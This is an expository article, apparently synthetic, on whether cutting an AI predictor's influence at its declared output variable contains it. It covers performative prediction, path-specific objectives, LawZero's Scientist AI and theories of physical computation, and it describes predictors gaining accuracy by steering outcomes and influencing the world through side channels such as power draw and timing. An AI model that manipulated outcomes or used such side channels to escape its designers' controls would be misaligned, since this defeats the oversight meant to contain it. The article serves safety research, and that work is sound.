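# The physical boundary of a predictor's output variable

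## What does it mean to cut a predictor's influence at its output?

In AI safety research, a predictor is a system whose only task is to answer questions about the world with values or probabilities. For more than a decade, researchers have proposed building very capable AI in this restricted form, often under the name "oracle AI", reasoning that a system that only makes predictions should be safer than one that pursues goals by acting. A known weakness of the proposal is that people act on forecasts, so a forecast can change the event it describes. A predictor may then score better on accuracy by changing the event than by describing it well.

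One family of remedies starts from a causal diagram. One node, called the output variable, represents the answer that the predictor releases, and arrows run from it to whatever the answer influences. Cutting the predictor's influence means removing influence that leaves this node, either in the causal model that designers use to evaluate answers or in the set-up in which they train the predictor. But the machine that computes the answer also draws power, takes time and gives off heat, whether or not anybody reads the answer, and the diagram may have no arrows for these effects. How much a cut achieves therefore depends on how the output variable relates to the physical machine.

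### Why accuracy can reward influence

The underlying problem is now called *performative prediction*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, defines it as a situation in which making a prediction can change reality, and concentrates on predictions that change the quantity they are about. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, recounts that economists, sociologists and philosophers argued from the 1920s to the 1950s over whether anyone could predict social events at all, given that a public prediction can bring about or prevent its own fulfilment.

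Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, give two examples of a question-answering system whose reward depends on being right. In the first, the system predicts next week's price of a stock, and traders act on the answer, which may make it wrong. In the second, a respected system answers that a company will go bankrupt, which may scare off investors and so bankrupt it. Their diagram has an arrow from the answer to the state of the world and another from the state of the world to the reward. This chain gives the system an incentive to influence the world. The term is technical and doesn't imply desire. It means that control over the state of the world would raise the best achievable reward.

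This kind of incentive does not necessarily shape the trained system, because many training methods never score a forecast on an outcome that the forecast influenced. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes two ways the behaviour could arise anyway. A model trained only on historical data might generalise badly once it is used where it can affect outcomes and has information that it can do so, or developers might build powerful models by some process other than gradient-based updating.

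Suppose a town's electricity load tomorrow will be 100 megawatts (MW) on average, with random noise of standard deviation 1 MW. The town has a control scheme that switches on if either the announced forecast or demand itself reaches 105 MW. Once on, it holds the load at exactly 105 MW. A forecaster announces one number and is penalized by the squared difference between it and the actual load.

If the forecaster announces 100, the scheme stays off unless noise alone reaches five standard deviations, which is rare enough to ignore. The expected penalty is the variance of the noise, which is 1. If the forecaster announces 105, the scheme switches on, the load is exactly 105, and the penalty is 0. Both forecasts are correct on average, but the higher one scores better because it triggers the scheme, which removes the noise from the load.

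### Causal models and interventions

A structural causal model consists of a set of variables and, for each variable, an equation that computes its value from its direct causes and from random noise. The town needs five variables. Write $A$ for the announcement, $D$ for the demand that would occur without the scheme, $S$ for whether the scheme is on, $Y$ for the actual load and $L$ for the penalty:

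$$D = 100 + \varepsilon, \qquad S = 1 \text{ if } A \ge 105 \text{ or } D \ge 105, \text{ otherwise } 0,$$

$$Y = 105 \text{ if } S = 1, \text{ otherwise } D, \qquad L = (A - Y)^2.$$

The causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect. The announcement affects the penalty both directly ($A \to L$) and through the load ($A \to S \to Y \to L$).

An intervention, written $do(A = 105)$, replaces the equation for $A$ with the constant 105 and leaves every other equation unchanged. It can change variables downstream of $A$ but not those upstream. Observing $A$, by contrast, can provide evidence about what caused it. Everitt and colleagues use an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm can prompt a call from the security company. Somebody who hears the alarm has reason to suspect a burglar, but somebody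 who sets it off by hand learns nothing about burglars, even though the company may still call. Likewise, if the town's forecaster had access to weather data, an observed announcement of 105 would be evidence of a cold night, whereas an announcement set by $do(A = 105)$ would not be evidence about the weather.

With this notation one can say what it means for a forecast to be right when it affects its target. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, call a forecast $F$ of a quantity $Y$ correct if

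$$F = P(Y \mid do(F)),$$

that is, if the forecast distribution equals the distribution that results from issuing it. For a forecaster who announces a single number, the counterpart is that the number equals the expected load once announced. The town has two such numbers, 100 and 105. Other situations have none. In a stylised epidemic that Boeken and colleagues describe, policy makers impose social distancing exactly when the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing always works. A high forecast then prevents the infections, a low one permits them, and every possible forecast is wrong.

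Ordinary scoring may fail to elicit a correct forecast even where one exists. When forecasts don't affect outcomes, squared error is a proper score, meaning that its expected penalty is lowest at the true mean. Boeken and colleagues prove that classical proper scores do not in general stay proper once forecasts influence outcomes. For example, if the town's announcement trigger moves from 105 to 105.5 and nothing else changes, announcing 105.5 produces a load of 105 and a penalty of 0.25. An honest forecast of 100 still has a penalty of 1, so the false forecast gets the best score.

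Another approach is to ask for conditional forecasts of the load with the scheme on and the load with it off. Neither load depends on the announcement, so a correct answer is guaranteed to exist. But Boeken and colleagues show that classical scores can fail here too, because the forecast may still influence which condition occurs and therefore which part of the forecast is checked. They offer repairs, including a score built from unbiased estimates of the gap between the forecast and the distribution it induces. A cut instead changes which effects of the announcement enter the score.

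### Taking one path out of the score

A designer wants to keep the direct route $A \to L$, along which the penalty changes only because the announced number is nearer to the load or further from it, and to remove the route through the load. Holding the load fixed at 100 would remove too much, because it would also delete the noise, and an announcement of 100 would appear to incur no penalty. Pearl (2001) makes the same point in *Direct and Indirect Effects* with a drug that causes headaches. Eliminating the headaches that the drug causes differs from setting everyone's headaches to zero, since people get headaches for other reasons. The manufacturer wants to deactivate the path from drug to headache and leave headaches otherwise free to vary.

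Pearl defines a *path-specific effect* as the effect that a cause has on an outcome through a chosen set of active arrows alone. To calculate it, we choose a reference value for the cause and work out the value every other variable would take under it. We then rewrite each variable's equation so that it receives the new values of its direct causes along active arrows and their reference values along all other arrows. The path-specific effect is the change in the outcome within this rewritten model.

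Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn the definition into something a system can be trained on. They split the world into ordinary state and "delicate" state $Z$, meaning parts of the world that are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a user's political beliefs. Their *path-specific objective* for an action $a$, relative to a default action $\bar a$, is, up to a constant that does not depend on $a$,

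$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}(\epsilon).$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the total reward, $\pi$ the policy assumed for later actions, $\epsilon$ the random noise, and $Z_{\bar a}$ the value the delicate state would have taken under the default action $\bar a$. The score therefore measures the reward from action $a$ in a world where the delicate state evolved as if the system had done $\bar a$. No path then leads from the action through the delicate state to the reward, so the system has no incentive to control that state.

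In the town, the load is the delicate state and the announcement is the action. The default announcement is 100. The cut penalty for announcing $a$ is the expected value of $(a - Y_{100})^2$, where $Y_{100}$ is the load that would follow an announcement of 100. This equals $(a - 100)^2 + 1$. The penalty is now 26 for announcing 105 and still 1 for announcing 100, so the self-fulfilling forecast no longer has an advantage.

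The result depends on which default the designer chose. If the default had been 105, the scheme would already be on in the comparison world, and the cut penalty would favour 105.

| Announcement | Penalty with no cut | Cut, default 100 | Cut, default 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 1 | 1 | 25 |
| 105 MW | 0 | 26 | 0 |

A default thus selects the world that the predictor has to describe. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set one. The most principled simulates how the delicate state would evolve under some trustworthy policy. A rougher method applies a rule for how the state usually drifts, and the crudest freezes it at its present value. In each case the substituted value must not depend on the action under evaluation, even indirectly, or the incentive comes back. The designer also needs a way to estimate a load that never occurred, since the town hears only one announcement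 a day. Beyond a single time step, experiments cannot in general settle such quantities, and Farquhar and colleagues compute them in simulation. (A "counterfactual oracle" handles the difficulty differently, by scoring only answers that nobody reads.)

Taylor (2016) worked out an earlier version of this idea in *Maximizing a Quantity While Ignoring Effect Through Some Channel* and credited the original thought to Chris Olah. Let $A$ be the action, $B$ the channel to ignore and $C$ the outcome that matters. Draw one action from a distribution $d$ and let it determine $B$. Draw a second action from a distribution $d'$ and let it, together with that $B$, determine $C$. The value of $d'$ against $d$ is the expected utility of $C$, and $d$ is optimal if no $d'$ has a higher value against $d$ than $d$ itself. The default here is the system's own behaviour, which is held fixed while alternatives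 are compared with it. An optimal $d$ always exists, but it need not be unique. In the town, with the load as channel $B$, always announcing 100 is optimal. Always announcing 105 is also optimal, because no other number scores better given a load of 105. An outside default of 100 removes the second solution, but somebody has to choose that default.

The cut changes only how the forecaster is scored. The real announcement still goes out, the control scheme still responds to it, and a forecaster trained on the cut penalty can still affect the town through its answer. Farquhar and colleagues show this in a simulated content recommender, where users grow more interested in whatever topics they see. Ordinary training pushed users towards more predictable tastes. Training on the path-specific objective slowed the drift in preferences at comparable accuracy but didn't stop it, and even a recommender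 that chose at random caused some drift. Their method protects a part of the world only if that part is "stable", meaning that influence nobody is optimising for is unlikely to do harm there, and they concede that stability is hard to prove.

### The released answer as a variable of its own

The most developed current design is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a non-profit laboratory that Yoshua Bengio founded. For an early version, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed asking for the probability of an event on the assumption that the AI's output has no influence on reality, for instance because somebody deletes it at once. Heitzig objects that anyone who reads the answer makes the assumption false. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer describes a world in which the output had no influence, not the real one. The objection has no force in the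 town, where a forecast of 100 is right whether or not anyone hears it. It is decisive in the epidemic, where publishing the no-influence forecast of "many infections" prevents those infections.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the trained predictor from the deployed answer. The trained predictor $Q$ is a function that takes a statement $y$ and a context $x$ and returns a number $Q(y \mid x)$ strictly between 0 and 1, stored to a fixed number of bits. It keeps no memory of earlier queries. Training drives it towards the Bayesian posterior, which is the result of conditioning a broad prior over causal models on a fixed dataset. The deployed answer $\widetilde Q(y \mid x)$ is what the surrounding software releases, either a number or a special symbol for "no prediction". It can differ from $Q(y \mid x)$ because the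 software withholds an answer when $Q$ predicts that releasing it would make a designated harm too much more likely than withholding it would.

$\widetilde Q$ is part of the causal model. For each query and each bit position, Bengio and colleagues add a true-or-false statement about that bit of the released answer, and each statement is a variable that can have causes and effects like any other. They build the set in rounds because a released answer can become the subject of a further query, which has its own released answer. They allow only causal models in which released answers never cause the training records.

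Their Requirement 3.28 governs how $Q$ must treat these variables. The predictor must answer questions of the form $Q(y \mid x, do(\widetilde Q(a \mid b) = q))$, meaning the probability of $y$, given $x$, if the system releases the value $q$ in answer to the query about $a$ given $b$. Because the release is an intervention, it may change the predictor's probabilities for later events but not for earlier ones. For example, releasing a forecast of high load can raise the probability that the town's scheme will switch on, but it cannot count as evidence that last night was cold. The requirement also forbids any signal from flowing back through $\widetilde Q$ to update $Q$. It accompanies a broader condition, consequence-invariance, under which no training signal may depend on the effects of releasing the answers.

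There remains the choice of what to release. For each candidate value $q$, the predictor gives one definite probability for what would happen if the software released $q$. A coherent answer is a value that survives its own release:

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\ do(\widetilde Q(y \mid x) = q)\big).$$

This is the correctness condition of Boeken and colleagues with the predictor's own beliefs in place of the true distribution, and it has the same difficulty. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the equation may have several solutions or none. If there are none, the software can release a value that nearly satisfies it. If there are several, the software must choose by explicit, audited criteria, such as a lower predicted probability of harm. In the town, with expected load in place of probability, the software would have to choose between 100 and 105.

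Heitzig argues that a capable system might learn to exploit any such choice, and proposes to remove it by having the system report a set of values that a mathematical rule fixes in advance. The rule starts with the world's reaction to no answer, then adds the reaction to every answer already in the set until nothing new appears. If silence leaves the town's load at 100 on average, the rule returns only 100, because announcing 100 also leaves the load there. This result depends on treating silence as the baseline, much as the path-specific objective depends on its default. Heitzig also gives a variant that includes every self-consistent single answer, which in the town would include 105 again.

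The path-specific objective of Farquhar and colleagues replaces the announcement's effect with the effect of a default when computing the score. The LawZero design of Bengio and colleagues lets the predictor forecast the real effect of a release but keeps that effect out of training. Both designs require knowing which variable to intervene on. Taylor warned in 2016 that defining the channel precisely would be difficult in any practical application, and Farquhar and colleagues list the choice of the graph's nodes among their open problems, because in real settings "it is unclear how to carve up reality."

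For a predictor, the first difficulty is deciding which physical events the output variable stands for. The bits of $\widetilde Q$ record which number the system released, but not how long the computation took or how much electricity it used. The town's control scheme has a second trigger, demand, and if the forecaster's computer runs on the town's grid, it adds to that demand before it has announced anything.

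## How does an abstract output relate to the machine that produces it?

In the town's causal model, the announcement $A$ is a single node with a single value. The forecaster's computer is a physical object with a temperature, a power cable and billions of transistors that change state. The causal diagram doesn't specify which physical events amount to "$A$ is 105", so somebody has to decide that before applying $do(A = 105)$ to the real town. The events could be a pattern of charge in the computer's memory, digits on a control-room screen, or the words of an operator who reads the digits out.

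### Machines without fixed channels

Many formal theories of AI assume that an agent affects its environment only through its defined output. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate this assumption in *Embedded Agency* with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game is a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of pixels. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, has the same structure. The agent sends out an action, the environment sends back an observation and a reward, and nothing else passes between them.

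Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to affect and is made of the same pieces as the rest of it. No part of that world is marked as her controller, and her actions are just more facts about the environment. Demski and Garrabrant list the lack of well-defined input and output channels first among the things that make such embedded agents hard to describe. A forecaster's computer is in Emmy's position even if it is not an agent in any interesting sense, because the difficulty comes from being a physical part of the world. The town's causal model nevertheless describes the computer as if it had Alexei's controller.

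Copies make the channels even harder to identify. Demski and Garrabrant imagine two robots with the same code and the same experiences. One of them, Emmy, might think she controls both robots or only one, depending on where she draws the boundary around herself. Predictors are also easy to copy. Suppose a neighbouring town runs the same forecasting program on the same data, so that both towns' machines announce 100. Setting $A$ to 105 changes one town's forecast if $A$ stands for the digits on one screen, but changes both forecasts if $A$ stands for the value that the program computes.

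*Embedded Agency* is an informal survey of open problems, and it gives no rule for locating an output in a physical machine.

### The output as what still matters far away

One proposal from AI alignment research is to find the output by asking which facts about a machine make a difference at a distance. It rests on a general idea about abstraction, which is that distant parts of a detailed model are independent of each other once we know a short summary of each. The plasma inside a star is enormously complicated, but another star far away responds only to its total mass, its momentum and the position of its centre of mass. Write $M$ for the full microscopic state of a machine, $F$ for the later state of things far from it, and $O(M)$ for a summary of $M$. The summary is sufficient if

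$$P(F \mid M) = P(F \mid O(M)),$$

so that somebody who knows the summary learns nothing more about distant events from the remaining detail.

A two-line program sets $x$ to 12 and then prints $5x + 3$. When it runs on a laptop, the number 63 appears on the screen. This takes machine code, values in registers and specific transistor voltages at specific times. The source code specifies none of these details, and a user sitting nearby sees none of them. Air molecules, cables and other noisy things between the laptop and the rest of the world wipe out nearly all the fine detail. On this account, 63 is the output because it gets through. The input is the corresponding summary of the rest of the world, meaning whatever out there still affects the laptop.

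The people who design chips, compilers and operating systems therefore have two jobs. They have to make the surviving summary match what the source code specifies, and they have to stop anything else from getting out. If some other aspect of the run is visible from outside, the abstraction leaks. A user can open the case and probe the transistors, but then the user has broken the abstraction and the description "a program that prints 63" is no longer complete. "Far away" need not mean physical distance, and it has to take account of the instruments that people have. A detail that is invisible from across the desk may be plain to somebody with a good enough sensor. (Researchers have measured many such leaks in real machines.)

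Suppose that a long run of the forecaster's program adds 2 MW to the town's demand, raising the average from 100 to 102 MW while the standard deviation stays at 1 MW. The threshold that switches on the control scheme is now three standard deviations above the average instead of five, so the chance that demand alone sets it off rises from about 1 in 3.5 million to about 1 in 740. The announced number is then no longer a sufficient summary of the machine, because the rest of the town also responds to its power draw. If the output includes everything about the machine that matters far away, it consists of both the announced number and the power draw, but the causal model has a node only for the number.

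On this account, outputs are more sharply defined than inputs. Information about a distant object reaches a person's brain through a long chain of causes, and we can say that the person begins at the eye, the photoreceptors or the optic nerve. All three carry much the same information about the object, so the choice makes almost no difference to the high-level model, and the model doesn't specify which one is the input. It contains summaries of the environment and the agent, but not the raw data that reaches the agent. Oddly, this means an agent can be uncertain about its own inputs, because they are facts about the environment that arrive through a noisy channel.

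The agent's output is one of the objects in the high-level model. The test for what belongs to it is whether the agent takes itself to control that thing when it makes plans. This leaves the boundary partly open, since a driver may count the car as part of herself while driving. The test also fits a predictor badly, because a system whose only task is to answer questions need not make plans in which it treats anything as under its control. For such a system, a sharp boundary has to come from the physical summary or from designers who declare in advance which quantity is the answer.

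### The output as a reading of a physical state

Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2014) give a different account in *When does a physical system compute?*, one that makes that declaration central. They ask what separates a laptop running a calculation from a stone lying on the floor. If every physical process counts as computing, they argue, calling something a computer is uninformative. Their answer depends on a *representation relation*, $\mathcal R$, which maps a physical state to an abstract description of it. In an ordinary computer, for example, it maps a high voltage to 1 and a low voltage to 0.

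With this relation there are two routes from a starting state $\mathbf p$ to an answer. We can describe the starting state abstractly and apply the rules of the computation, $C$, on paper. Or we can let the machine run, so that its physical dynamics $\mathbf H$ take it to a new state, and describe that state at the end. Drawn as a diagram, the routes form two ways round a square. The diagram commutes if they arrive at the same place, exactly or within a tolerated error:

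$$C(\mathcal R(\mathbf p)) \approx \mathcal R(\mathbf H(\mathbf p)).$$

Suppose we want to add the binary numbers 01 and 10. We set the voltages in two registers to represent them, the hardware changes the voltages, and we read the final ones as 11. We don't work out the sum on paper because past testing makes us confident that we would get the same answer. Horsman and colleagues say that a device computes when its user relies on its physical behavior to learn what the abstract calculation would have given. They require a well-tested theory of the device, a way to encode inputs and decode outputs, at least one physical operation that takes input states to output states, and diagrams that commute, meaning that the physical process and the abstract calculation lead to the same result.

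The decoding is partly up to the designers, and it affects what the machine computes. For example, a logic gate whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high computes AND if high stands for 1, but OR if high stands for 0, because its output is then 0 only when both inputs are 0. *When does a control system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a switch, where "up" can equally well stand for 0 or 1.

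Something has to maintain the convention, but it need not be a person. The 2026 paper calls it the *representational entity* and gives bacteria as an example. In a control system, the regulated equipment can fill the user's role, as the heating does for a thermostat. A convention could likewise be wired into the town's control scheme, using a relay that treats certain signals from the forecaster's computer as "105 or more".

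A representation depends on a theory of the device, so it can be mistaken. In 2011 the OPERA experiment appeared to find neutrinos travelling faster than light. The physicists had misread their apparatus because a cable connected in an unexpected way gave detection events the wrong times. The operators of a forecasting system could make the same kind of mistake if they trusted a screen that showed a different number from the one the software had released.

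For a predictor, the diagram's omissions matter more. It compares only the chosen representation's descriptions of the starting and final states. A machine that takes a second and one that takes an hour can both make it commute, and so can machines that draw very different amounts of power. Engineers could therefore prove that the town's computer calculates its forecasts correctly without learning anything about how its runs affect the grid.

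### The output as a division of possible histories

Wolpert's *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems* gives the most permissive definition. It starts from the set of all possible histories of the universe, each of which covers all of time and obeys the laws of physics. Any physical quantity is then a function of the history. An output is a *partition* of this set, which divides it into groups so that every history belongs to exactly one. In the town, one group contains every history in which the screen shows 100 at six o'clock, another contains every history in which it shows 105, and so on. Histories in the same group have the same number on the screen at that time but can differ in everything else, including how long the run took and how much power it used.

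An input is another partition of the same set, and a physical computer is an input partition together with an output partition. The computer doesn't have to be an object in a particular place, and Wolpert allows it to be the whole universe. The output must include the question as well as the answer, since "105" means nothing to somebody who doesn't know what question it answers.

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) explains where an output's meaning comes from much as Horsman and colleagues do. A display on a prediction machine is a physical pattern, and it becomes a prediction when a scientist can use it to answer questions such as "will the load be 105?" If a video camera records a falling tree but encrypts the film in a way the scientist cannot undo, the scientist does not observe the fall by watching the film, however closely the film depends on the fall. The paper also describes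 a variant without the scientist, in which the hardware's configuration fixes the question and a two-valued output gives the answer.

### What Wolpert's limit on prediction proves

Wolpert uses this framework to prove that no predictor can be infallible about everything. The simplest version is in Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*. For a history $u$, write $s(u)$ for how the device is set up, $c(u)$ for its answer, which is either yes ($1$) or no ($-1$), and $g(u)$ for the quantity that it is supposed to predict. The device *infers* $g$ if, for every possible value $v$ of $g$, there is a setting $x$ such that

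$$\text{for every history } u \text{ with } s(u) = x: \quad c(u) = 1 \text{ exactly when } g(u) = v.$$

For instance, a device infers whether the sky will be cloudy at noon if one of its settings guarantees a correct answer to "will it be cloudy?" and another guarantees a correct answer to "will it be clear?"

The theorem is that every device fails to infer at least one quantity. The proof uses the device's own answer as that quantity. If the device is asked "Will your answer be no?", both yes and no are wrong, so no setting can guarantee a right answer.

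Two devices are *distinguishable* if every setting of one is compatible with every setting of the other. By another theorem, two distinguishable devices cannot each infer the other's answer. If they could, we could set one to predict the other's answer and set the other to predict the opposite of the first one's answer, which would be a contradiction. The theorem requires distinguishability because devices whose settings constrain each other can sometimes infer each other's answers.

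Wolpert also shows that some questions cannot even be put to a computer. If a computer has $n$ possible outputs, there are $2^n$ yes-or-no questions about which one it will produce. Each output includes a question, so the computer can handle at most $n$ different questions. If two computers could each handle every yes-or-no question about the other's output, each would need more possible outputs than the other, which is impossible.

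These results don't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or limited computing power. They would hold for an infinitely fast computer, and even for one that received the correct answer as part of its input. They also don't require the answer to influence the target, and the result about pairs still holds if the devices are physically isolated from each other after they start.

But they prove less than the phrase "limits of prediction" suggests. For each device, there is some question that it isn't guaranteed to answer correctly. A different device may be able to answer it, and the theorem doesn't show that the question matters to anyone. Inference in this sense also requires a guaranteed yes or no, whereas the predictors in AI safety proposals report probabilities. (Wolpert has a separate result for uncertain devices, which limits the product of two devices' error probabilities.) The theorem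 also doesn't show that a forecast can never allow for its own effects. Wolpert explicitly rejects that claim because engineers routinely allow for such effects in adaptive control. In the town, an announcement of 100 is right on average even though the control scheme responds to announcements.

Cutting the output's influence still leaves an awkward question, though a different one. Suppose that designers score the predictor as if it had given the default answer "no". In that comparison world, the correct reply to "will your answer be no?" is "yes". The predictor therefore says "yes" and gets a perfect score, even though this reply is false about the answer it actually gave.

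### Moving the boundary

So far we have held the machine fixed and chosen which of its features to call the output. *Cartesian frames* let us change what counts as the machine. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a frame as a set of options for an agent, a set of possible environments, and a rule that gives the outcome for each combination. A small frame can be written as a table with options as rows and environments as columns. The "agent" need not be an agent in the usual sense, since a row can stand for any way a machine might be.

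Suppose the town's forecasting program can do a short run or a long run, and a long run adds 2 MW to demand. To keep the table small, assume everyone else's demand is either 100 or 104 MW. Each table entry shows whether the control scheme is on.

| Machine | Others use 100 MW | Others use 104 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Announces 100, short run | off | off |
| Announces 100, long run | off | on |
| Announces 105, short run | on | on |
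| Announces 105, long run | on | on |

Under a tighter boundary, the machine is only the thing that makes the announcement, and the length of the run belongs to its environment. Garrabrant and colleagues call this change *externalising* a choice, and the reverse *internalising*. They compare externalising to taking the point of view of one player in a team, for whom the other players are part of the environment.

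| Machine | 100 MW, short run | 100 MW, long run | 104 MW, short run | 104 MW, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announces 100 | off | off | off | on |
| Announces 105 | on | on | on | on |

Narrowing the boundary changes what the machine controls, although the eight outcomes and everything physical stay the same. The framework replaces "output" with *controllable*. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the post that set out the idea, calls a fact controllable if some row guarantees it and some other row rules it out. With the wide boundary, the machine controls whether the scheme is on, since announcing 105 guarantees it and announcing 100 after a short run rules it out. With the narrow boundary, announcing 105 still guarantees that the scheme is on, but no row rules it out, so the machine no longer controls whether it is on.

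The post tentatively suggests that the exact boundary may matter less if we think in terms of what an agent can bring about. A speaker, for example, need not decide whether the output is the movement of the mouth or the words, because anyone who can ensure one can ensure the other. This works for points along a reliable chain, such as the number in the forecaster's memory and the digits on the screen, but not for the forecaster's running time, which can vary while the announcement stays the same.

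Frames also show how a leak can depend on the level of description. The two rows for announcing 105 are identical, so the theory treats them as the same option, even though one uses more power. If a long run added only 0.5 MW, the two rows for announcing 100 would also be identical, and the table would no longer show any effect of the run's length. The effect would reappear if the entries recorded the town's demand to the nearest tenth of a megawatt.

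### A fact about the machine or a choice by the modeller?

The abstraction account comes closest to making the output a fact about the machine. Once someone specifies what counts as far away and how precise the instruments there are, physics determines which details get through. In Horsman and colleagues' account, we choose the convention, but the machine must behave so that the diagram commutes, which rules out many conventions. Wolpert's definition accepts any partition, even a useless one, and physics matters only when we ask what the resulting device can infer. With a Cartesian frame, we explicitly choose the boundary, but not what the machine can control within it.

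Even when the laws of a simulated world are completely known, someone still has to choose which parts of it count as an agent's input, output and internal state. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) models an agent as an automaton inside such a world. It proves that the automaton interacts with its surroundings like a textbook agent if, over some fixed number of time steps, its input is exactly the part of the outside world that affects its internal state.

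The part of a system's current state that determines an output can depend on how many steps ahead the output is. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells that change according to their neighbours, a cell's colour one step from now depends on the 8 cells around it, and its colour two steps from now depends on the 24 around it. Supply voltage and room temperature also affect a real computer's internal state, so its current state and inputs determine its later state only if the modeller counts voltage and temperature as inputs or uses a description coarse enough that they make no difference.

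When the designers of a predictor declare that certain bits are the released answer, they make the kind of choice that Horsman and colleagues describe. Without such a declaration, there would be no output to score or cut. (Whether setting those bits has a definite physical meaning is a separate problem.) But the designers cannot decide by declaration which features of the machine affect the rest of the world. A cut at the declared variable covers the machine's whole influence only if those features are the same as the declared ones. In the town they differ, provided a long run adds 2 MW. For any real predictor, whether they match depends on the hardware, what it is connected to and who is measuring it, none of which appears in the causal diagram.

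## What does running a predictor change besides the answer it gives?

In the LawZero design, the released answer $\widetilde Q(y \mid x)$ is either a number or an abstention, but the causal model can also include variables about the run that produced it. Bengio and colleagues let the model's variables stand for statements in ordinary language, such as "the forecasting computer drew more than 2 MW at six o'clock". The predictor can give a probability for that statement, but the variable it stands for is separate from the released answer.

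Runs that release the same number can easily differ in their other physical effects. The predictor can answer from a single pass through a neural network, or it can sample explanatory statements, estimate their probabilities and average the results, which takes more computing. The released number has the same form either way. The machine runs even when the output is an abstention mark, because the software decides to abstain only after the predictor has compared the risks of releasing and withholding the number. A harm caused by the run itself would raise the probability of harm in both cases, so it would not count against the release. The predictor keeps no memory between queries, but a processor that has just answered a hard question is still warmer when the next one arrives.

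Running a predictor can have effects that don't pass through the released answer, called *running effects*. If such an effect is the same whenever the machine is on, it can change the world, but nobody can learn anything about a particular question from it. If it varies with the program, training can change it by changing the program. If it varies with the question, the outside world can respond differently to different questions before the machine releases an answer.

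| Running effect | Present whenever the machine is on | Varies with the program | Varies with the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and heat | Idle power, some cooling | Yes, strongly | Yes, if some questions take more work |
| Duration and time of release | No | Yes | Often |
| Electromagnetic and acoustic emissions | Background noise | Yes | Sometimes |
| Use of shared resources | Space, a grid connection | Yes | Yes |
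| What people infer from the run | That somebody is running the machine | If they can tell programs apart | If they know which questions take longest |

### Energy and heat

The best recent measurements come from the training of large AI models. Thousands of accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic, compute in step and then wait while they exchange results or save their progress. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that during these pauses a facility's power can fall within seconds from near its maximum to an idle floor of 20–25%. The machines draw this idle power just by being on, and any power above it depends on the program they are running.

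*EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a training job on 50,000 graphics processors (GPUs) might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating. An Nvidia H100, a common GPU for this work, cuts its power draw by 80% almost instantly, and in one rack's power trace the deepest dips came about every 22 seconds. A fast gas turbine, which can change its output by 10 to 20 MW a minute, would need roughly one and a half to three minutes to follow a 28 MW drop that the GPUs complete in milliseconds. The changes are bigger at the largest sites, and *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) gives ramps of tens to hundreds of MW per second when thousands of accelerators synchronise.

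Jensen and colleagues estimate that each GPU draws about 560 watts more when computing than when waiting, so a run of the town's forecaster that adds 2 MW would occupy about 3,600 GPUs. That is a modest share of a large training cluster, but far more hardware than one electricity forecast should need.

The effect of a power swing on the grid depends on its frequency as well as its size. *Large Data Center Load Study Considerations* (2025), from the Energy Systems Integration Group, an association of grid specialists, describes simulations of a load that varied between 25 and 100 MW close to a generator. At two swings a second, the alternating torque in the generator was 0.233 times a reference value. At twelve swings a second, it was about 22 times larger, at 5.124 times the reference value, presumably because twelve per second is close to a rate at which the shaft naturally twists. A waveform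 modelled on a measured AI training job produced a torque of 0.042 times the reference value, and adding a twelve-per-second oscillation raised it to 0.993. Two programs with the same average power draw could therefore affect a nearby generator very differently.

Grid authorities already treat this as a practical problem. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, issued an alert that requires grid companies to take seven actions on computational loads. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that it issued the alert because it had seen large load reductions and oscillations that happen within seconds and leave operators little or no time to respond. The loads covered by the alert include AI training, cryptocurrency mining and ordinary data-centre work (NERC, 2026).

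The most dramatic events, however, came from having large computers connected to the grid, whichever programs they were running. On 10 July 2024 a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia led data centres to switch to backup power, which took about 1.5 gigawatts (GW) of demand off the grid. A similar fault on 22 July 2026 removed an estimated 3.9 GW in two stages, and the grid's frequency rose from its normal 60 cycles per second to about 60.092. Protection equipment made the switch in response to the voltage, and the computers could keep working on backup power. Mughees and colleagues also describe an oscillation of about 14.7 cycles per second that investigators traced to a single Virginia campus. The most likely source was the control of the campus's power-conversion equipment, interacting with a weak part of the grid.

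Unlike in training, a predictor in use answers separate requests. Mughees and colleagues note that when a model generates text, nobody knows how much energy a request will take until the generation ends. The energy can therefore vary with the question. In a large facility, one question's share would normally be too small to notice among everybody else's. The town is unusual because a single run adds 2% to its demand.

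Nearly all the electricity a predictor uses becomes heat, and removing that heat takes more electricity. In a facility of typical modern efficiency, cooling and electrical losses outside the computing equipment account for about 9–17% of the facility's energy use. Cooling lags behind computing, so a run can keep affecting the grid after the machine has released its answer.

### Duration, emissions and shared hardware

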